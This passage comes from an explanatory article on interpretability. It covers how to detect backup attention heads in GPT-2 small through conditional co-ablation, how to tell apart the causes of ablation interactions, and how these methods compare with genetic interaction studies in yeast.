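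Gong and colleagues tested the method against Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup heads in GPT-2 small. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives 0.5. The table compares three measures of a head's importance, each calculated in the intact model, after removing the name movers, and as the change between the two.

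| Measure | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Conditional co-ablation, in the top right cell, reaches 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model attribution method tested. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the intact-model methods aren't given information about which heads are the name movers. In the last column, which is a fairer test of the estimators, GradDrop does almost as well as ablation when it is applied in both states and one result is subtracted from the other. Comparing the two states therefore matters much more than the choice between gradients and ablations.

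The sum of pairwise interactions with the name movers also worked well, with an AUC of 0.927. Higher-order terms seem to add little to the ranking in this circuit, and the main practical advantage of conditional co-ablation is that it needs half as many runs.

Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one, instead of subtracting, put all eight in the top 20 and raised the AUC to 0.984. This makes sense because the size measure squares the logit changes, so a head whose effect rises from 1.0 to 1.1 gains 0.21, while a dormant head whose effect rises from 0 to 0.4 gains only 0.16. Gong and colleagues keep the subtraction because it has an exact link to the interactions and avoids dividing by effects close to zero.

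The list of backups isn't a perfect reference either, since several of its heads barely responded to the loss of the name movers in other measurements. Wang and colleagues also chose the listed heads by looking at what happened after a knockout, which could favour methods that do the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation identified the five heads in this set with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

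Any strong disturbance might have made the same heads look important. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in damage, size of the logit change and depth. When they used these sets as S, the AUC for the documented backups fell to about 0.40 on average. The growth of the backups therefore depends on which heads are missing.

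### Completing a circuit

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete. They used a variant of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which compares the damage from removing the name movers from the full model with the damage from removing them from the circuit alone. The difference, called incompleteness, is the size of the interaction between the name movers and everything the circuit leaves out.

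A circuit without the backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most after the knockout lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the knockout, regardless of their earlier effects, lowered it further, to 0.18, but only one of those heads was a documented backup. Low incompleteness therefore doesn't show that the added heads are the backups.

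They also compared removing the name movers and the selected heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 when they chose the additional heads at random. The advantage is modest, though the selected heads came closer on the full set of output probabilities.

### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has a comparable list of backups, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by applying their freezing test to one head at a time. They used name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads as primary sets, with three kinds of prompt for each set, and calculated growth on separate prompts.

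The rank correlation between growth and measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123 (95 percent confidence interval +0.047 to +0.201). It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. Many heads probably contribute almost no repair, and noise in their ranking would weaken the correlation. Even so, outside the name-mover case, growth is a poor guide to the full ranking of heads by repair.

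They also tested eight other models from six families, removing four induction heads together with the ten heads with the most growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average across families. AtP* did about as well, at 6.9 times. Both averages depend heavily on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was about 22. The test counts all the damage from removing the ten heads, including any that would occur if they were removed alone, so it shows that the method finds important heads but not that they are backups.

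### Choosing what to remove

The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher has to supply the primary set. The set doesn't have to be complete. In GPT-2 small, one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, and two gave 0.97. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers did more harm than leaving some name movers out, lowering the AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. Supplying the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers gave 0.69.

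The method can fail with a small primary set S when there are several complete spares. If A, B and C are interchangeable and S contains only A, then B and C can still replace each other after S is ablated. The effect of ablating either one alone doesn't grow, so the ranking doesn't show what to add to S. The method works with one name mover, probably because the backups in GPT-2 small are partial, so losing any of them still has some effect.

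Another option is to remove an entire circuit and search for a second one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections of the circuit it had found in each of four models, then ran the same gradient-based search on what was left. It found almost no second circuit that could do the task. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections, or one that can only be found with different data or another search objective. Removing a whole circuit can also disable a backup that shares its early stages, as the backup name movers share the S-inhibition heads with the main name movers.

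## Which structures can produce the same interaction, and which tests separate them?

If two copies feed a later unit that needs only one of them, they can give the same four scores as a component with a silent backup. A researcher therefore needs further experiments to tell the two arrangements apart.

### Eight causes and six tests

The table below covers five causes of a positive interaction and three causes of a negative one. A is the component the researcher removes first, and B is its partner. In the counterweight row, B opposes A's signal in the intact model and opposes it less once that signal is removed. In the serial chain, B reads A's output. In the shared bottleneck, A and B both feed a later unit that needs both signals. In the rows for normalisation, saturating scale and floor, A and B add their outputs directly to the final sum and neither affects the other.

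The six tests are:

- **Scale:** score the model by logit difference instead of probability or accuracy.
- **Normalisation:** hold σ at its value in the intact run.
- **Freezing:** hold all later components at their intact outputs, but let σ change.
- **Order:** compare the damage from removing B before and after removing A.
- **Graded removal:** scale A's output down in steps and record what B writes.
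- **Triple ablation:** remove an unrelated helpful component C, first alone and then with A and B already gone.

| Cause (sign of I) | Scale | Normalisation | Freezing | Order: effect of removing B | Graded: B's output as A shrinks | Triple: C's damage without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies (+) | I stays | I stays | I vanishes | No loss, then a large loss | Constant | Same |
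| Dormant backup (+) | I stays | I stays | I vanishes | No loss, then a large loss | Support grows | Same |
| Counterweight (+) | I stays | I stays | I vanishes | A gain, then little or no change | Opposition shrinks | Same |
| Normalisation (+) | I stays | I vanishes | I stays | A loss, then a larger loss | Constant | Larger |
| Saturating scale (+) | I vanishes | I stays | I stays | A loss, then a larger loss | Constant | Larger |
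| Serial chain (−) | I stays | I stays | I vanishes | A loss, then a smaller loss or none | Shrinks | Same |
| Shared bottleneck (−) | I stays | I stays | I vanishes | A loss, then a smaller loss or none | Constant | Same |
| Floor on performance (−) | I vanishes | I stays | I stays | A loss, then a smaller loss or none | Constant | Smaller |

These predictions assume that one cause acts alone. They also assume that the score is in logits, except in the two rows where the scale is the cause. For the saturating scale, C's damage grows only while the model remains fairly confident.

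The scale and normalisation tests are a sensible place to start because they can remove an interaction that has nothing to do with how A and B connect. The triple ablation is a useful check on both. If removing A and B also changes the effect of a component that has no connection to them, the cause probably acts on the whole model. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation during ablations, or using path patching instead of replacing a component's whole output, to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

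Freezing all later components removes five of the eight interactions, so it doesn't show which of the five was present. Freezing only B gives more information. If B is a backup or a counterweight, the damage from removing A rises to A's full direct effect. If B is the next step in a chain, removing A no longer does any damage, because B's output doesn't change. If A and B are parallel copies, or both feed a bottleneck, freezing B changes nothing.

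In the order test, the change in B's damage after A's removal always equals I, so an increase adds no new evidence about the cause. The damage values before and after do. Removing a counterweight that cancels 70 percent of A's signal x causes damage of −0.7x before A's removal and 0 afterwards. Removing a backup that restores 70 percent of x causes damage of 0 before and 0.7x afterwards.

Some components act as both backup and counterweight. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the backup head L11H2 caused damage of −0.36 with the name movers present and +0.24 without them. About 0.36 of the +0.60 interaction comes from the head no longer doing harm, and about 0.24 from its new support. This split is approximate because later components also respond to L11H2.

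A measure that keeps the sign of a head's contribution can also be better at finding backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one changed after the name movers were removed. This ranking had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.941 for ranking heads by how much the size of their ablation effect grew. The signed measure requires knowing both names, and it closely resembles the method Wang and colleagues originally used to identify the backups, which probably raises its AUC.

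A graded test can strengthen a signal as well as weaken it. Rushing and Nanda added varying amounts of a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads, then ran the head again. In GPT-2 medium, the contribution of head L21H1 fell in proportion to the amount added. A head that supplies only what is still missing would behave this way.

### Causes that remain hard to separate

A backup may be a parallel copy that another head suppresses. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups moved names on the Mary-and-John task too.

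Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups of heads respond to a signal that a name still needs to be copied, and that the first head to copy it also writes a signal that it has been copied. They call the broader idea the iterative inference hypothesis and describe it as speculative. If the hypothesis is right, "dormant" describes what a head does on certain prompts rather than a separate type of head. The six tests would classify the pair as a primary and a backup whether or not it is right.

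The tests also don't show how removing A affects B. B may read A's output directly or read from another component that depends on A. Freezing the components between A and B one at a time could distinguish these routes, but this is harder if several routes carry the same signal.

The hardest structures to tell apart are two copies of one mechanism and two different mechanisms that support the same answer. Both structures give the same results on all six tests because no test examines what information A and B use. Chen and colleagues' method would label both as OR gates.

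### Independent rules can interact strongly

Suppose a network uses two rules to separate French sentences from English ones. Rule A outputs 1 if the sentence contains the word "le", and rule B outputs 1 if it contains the letter "é". The rules share no weights, and neither takes the other's output as input. A readout adds the two outputs, caps the total at 1 and multiplies it by 4 to give the logit difference between "French" and "English".

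| The sentence contains | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Only "le" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "é" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On sentences with both cues, the interaction is as large as the whole score. This is not evidence of a unified mechanism, because the rules detect different things in different ways.

The sign also depends on the readout. If the readout requires both votes, the same two rules have an interaction of −4 on sentences with both cues.

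Because the readout is a shared stage, the interaction supports the weaker inference that the two effects meet at some nonlinear point. But every rule in this network feeds the same readout, so sharing it doesn't make two rules part of one mechanism.

Sentences with only one cue distinguish the independent rules from true copies. Two copies of a detector for "le" respond to the same sentences, so their interaction is +4 whenever either responds. The independent rules have an interaction of +4 only when both cues are present. If the test data never contain one cue without the other, ablation on those data can't distinguish the two cases.

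Changing the input can also help distinguish other arrangements. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* (Phenix, Morin and colleagues, 2011) models interactions in gene pathways that respond to an external signal, and derives rules from the model for inferring the order of the genes.

### A shared representation can leave effects additive

Suppose a second network has a unit M that combines all the network's evidence into a single number r, which is 1 for French and 0 for English. Two heads read r. Head A adds 3r to the logit difference, and head B adds r.

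On a French sentence, removing head A has an effect of 3, removing head B has an effect of 1, and removing both has an effect of 4. The interaction is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. Both heads depend entirely on the same representation, but their ablation effects add exactly because each head contributes a separate term to the final sum.

The components that feed the representation can also be additive. If two earlier units each supply half of r, removing either one lowers r to 0.5 and has an effect of 2. Removing both has an effect of 4, so their interaction is also zero, even though everything they contribute passes through a single number. A shared bottleneck therefore doesn't produce an interaction if it and everything after it respond linearly.

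The dependence appears only when the researcher removes M together with A or B. A and B each read from M, forming a chain with it, so I(M,A) = −3 and I(M,B) = −1. Testing only A with B would miss M, the one component that connects them. Whether two components' ablation effects add therefore doesn't establish whether the components belong to the same mechanism.

### What yeast geneticists found

Geneticists have faced the same problem with many more interactions, and they could check many of them against pathways known from other experiments. Most of this work uses baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Researchers delete each of two genes separately, then both together, and measure each strain's fitness, W, which is its growth rate relative to normal yeast.

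Damage is then 1 − W. If a pair of deletions slows growth more than expected, I is positive, but geneticists call the interaction negative or synthetic. In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both together. If the double mutant grows better than expected, I is negative, and geneticists call the interaction positive or alleviating. The signs below are those of I.

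Kelley and Ideker (2005) asked whether interacting genes belong to the same pathway or to different ones. They compared more than 4,800 known genetic interactions with separate evidence about which proteins bind to each other, which proteins bind to DNA, and which belong to known metabolic pathways. An interaction could fit a "within-pathway" model, where both genes work in one physically connected group, or a "between-pathway" model, where they belong to two groups.

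One of the two models accounted for 1,922 interactions, about 40 percent of the total. Between-pathway interactions were the more common kind. *Improved functional overview of protein complexes using inferred epistatic relationships* suggests this may be because parallel pathways are more likely to be redundant than the parts of a single pathway. *Prediction of Genetic Interactions Using Machine Learning and Network Properties* notes that the link with separate pathways was especially clear for synthetic lethal pairs.

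In yeast, a large positive interaction more often connected two compensating pathways than two parts of one pathway. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such interactions indicated a single mechanism. But about 60 percent of the interactions fitted neither model. Some of these may be unexplained because physical evidence is missing, and others may have causes that neither model covers.

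### Four definitions of "no interaction"

Geneticists also disagree about what fitness to expect when two mutations don't interact. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St. Onge and colleagues, 2008) compares four definitions. The table applies them to two single mutants with fitness 0.8 and 0.7, whose double mutant has fitness 0.6.

| Definition | Expected fitness of the double mutant | Expected value here | Sign of I if the double mutant has 0.6 |
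|---|---|---|---|
| Min | The smaller of Wx and Wy | 0.70 | Positive |
| Product | Wx × Wy | 0.56 | Negative |
| Log | log₂[(2^Wx − 1)(2^Wy − 1) + 1] | 0.55 | Negative |
| Additive | Wx + Wy − 1 | 0.50 | Negative |

The same three measurements give a synthetic interaction under the Min definition and an alleviating one under the other three definitions. Only the Additive definition matches I as defined for ablations.

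Mani and colleagues tested how the choice between Min and Product affects results in practice. They used growth measurements for 26 genes related to DNA repair to recheck 63 weak synthetic interactions that another study had found using Min. They confirmed 53 under Min but only 21 under Product, using the same growth data and changing only the expected value. At the time, 52 percent of the 13,901 synthetic interactions in a major yeast database were supported only by studies that used Min.

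They then asked which definition best identifies genes with related functions. Only 35 of the 323 tested pairs were of genes involved in the same specific process.

| Definition | Pairs with a negative I | Of these, pairs with a shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Min | 6 | 1 |
| Product | 18 | 11 |
| Additive | 26 | 16 |

About 61 percent of the pairs with a negative interaction under Product or Additive shared a specific function, compared with 11 percent of all tested pairs. Another 12 pairs interacted under Product or Additive but not under Min, and 10 of those shared a function. Min misses these pairs because it predicts that the double mutant will be exactly as sick as the worse single mutant, as happens when two genes work in a chain.

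Min sometimes even gives the interaction in a chain the wrong sign. The Mms4–Mus81 protein complex resolves DNA structures that an earlier stage of repair leaves behind. Losing the complex should matter less once the genes for the earlier stage are gone, so the interaction I should be negative. Mani and colleagues found four such pairs that only Min classified as synthetic.

To choose between the definitions, they assumed that most pairs of genes have no close functional relationship, so a good definition should put most pairs near zero. Product and Log did this best overall, although Min did better for some pairs with severe single-mutant defects. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, a later paper, uses the same criterion.

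The choice of definition matters less when the single effects are small. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* applies the Additive and Product definitions to the same yeast data and finds that they diverge. Algebraically, they differ by exactly D({x}) × D({y}). If each deletion reduces normal growth by 5 percent, the gap is 0.0025, and at 40 percent each it is 0.16. Mani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the four definitions when both single mutants kept more than 90 percent of normal fitness.

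Choosing a definition of interaction can amount to choosing a scale. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* points out that the Product rule becomes additive if one takes the logarithm of growth. Researchers who study networks could borrow Mani and colleagues' test by measuring many random pairs of components and checking whether their interactions centre on zero. Gong and colleagues did something similar and found that large random sets of heads were approximately additive in logit difference.

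### Profiles of many interactions

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built a far larger dataset of about 23 million yeast double mutants covering 5,416 genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. They deleted nonessential genes and used temperature-sensitive mutations to weaken essential ones without killing the cell.

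They listed each gene's interactions with all the other genes, called its profile, and measured how strongly each pair of profiles correlated. Genes whose profiles had correlations above 0.4 tended to belong to the same protein complex or pathway. Groups linked by correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 tended to share a broader biological process, and groups linked by correlations between 0.05 and 0.2 tended to share a cell compartment.

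The profiles also predicted previously unknown functions. An uncharacterised essential gene, which Costanzo and colleagues named *IPA1*, had a profile similar to those of genes that process the ends of messenger RNA. They tested a strain with a defective *IPA1* and found that it made errors in this processing.

A profile can reveal more than a single pair, as in the network with two independent rules. Suppose rule A reads a detector F and rule B reads a separate detector G. On a sentence with both cues, the interactions are as follows.

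| | F | A | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| A | 0 | – | +4 | +4 |
| G | +4 | +4 | – | 0 |
| B | +4 | +4 | 0 | – |

The large interactions are all between components on different routes, so grouping components by the size of their pairwise interactions would wrongly put A with B. Grouping them by interaction profile puts A with F and B with G. A and F, for example, don't interact with each other but have the same interactions with B and G.

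Costanzo and colleagues found that, for essential genes, a single positive interaction predicted membership of the same pathway or complex just as well as a similar interaction profile did. This was not true of nonessential genes. Among pairs with a positive interaction, 56 percent of essential pairs and 43 percent of nonessential pairs were functionally related, broadly defined as sharing a compartment, process or complex.

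Many negative interactions had general causes. Among essential genes, 78 percent of negative interactions connected genes that seemed to work in different compartments of the cell. Costanzo and colleagues attribute 46 percent to genes that affect the progress of cell division or the production and breakdown of proteins. For example, a mutation that delays cell division can give the cell time to correct another defect. Such a mutation can interact with many unrelated genes, much as a change in the final normalisation can affect many unrelated heads.

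### Partial removal can reverse the sign

The interactions inside protein complexes depended strongly on whether the genes were essential. Of 97 complexes encoded mostly by nonessential genes, 20 had an excess of negative interactions among their members and 5 an excess of positive ones. Of 44 complexes encoded mostly by essential genes, 35 had an excess of positive interactions and none an excess of negative ones.

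The type of mutation could explain this. Suppose a complex has two parts, its activity is the product of their working fractions, and growth reaches its maximum at half of full activity.

| Mutation | Growth with one part affected | Growth with both affected | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deletion | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Half of each part's function lost | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Both parts are necessary in both rows. Deleting one leaves nothing for the second deletion to damage, so they look like an AND pair. If each mutation removes only half of a part's function, the complex can tolerate one mutation but not both, so the parts look like an OR pair. Costanzo and colleagues compared different genes as well as different mutations, so their data don't prove that partial loss caused the reversal. Costanzo and colleagues do say that cells are less able to tolerate several partial losses in the same essential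 complex.

In a network, too, the sign of I may change between partial and full ablation if a researcher scales down both members of a pair. Anyone who compares interactions across pairs should therefore remove the same share of each component's signal.

Costanzo and colleagues examined 23 million double mutants but found few interactions for about 1,000 genes. They suggest that other growing conditions or genetic backgrounds may reveal more. They also expect that finding redundancy among duplicated genes will often require triple mutants, because a third gene can cover for the two that are missing. Pairwise tests miss redundancy among three interchangeable components in a network for the same reason.

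### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

Yeast cells have time to adapt to a deletion because they divide many times before anyone measures their growth. Mani and colleagues suspect that in some strains, new mutations had partly compensated for the original ones. An ablated network keeps all its weights, and any response to the ablation occurs within a single run.

Deleting a gene also has a clear meaning, because the cell no longer makes the protein. In a network, misleading replacement values can create interactions that have no close equivalent in a gene deletion.

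The Product rule shouldn't carry over to logit differences, because they can be negative. It multiplies the fractions that remain after each deletion, which makes sense for growth rates because they are positive. If two ablations each turn a logit difference of 2 into −1, the rule multiplies 2 by −0.5 twice and predicts +0.5 for the double ablation, although each ablation alone made the model favour the wrong answer. An additive expectation is more natural for logit differences because contributions to the residual stream add.

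Ablating every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take only a few minutes and give each head a profile of 143 interactions. Interpreting the profiles would be harder. In yeast, Kelley and Ideker could compare genetic interactions with physical evidence from different experiments. Researchers know the roles of the parts in only a few neural network circuits, and they identified many of those roles through ablation or patching, so agreement between the profiles and the known roles would be weaker evidence than in yeast.
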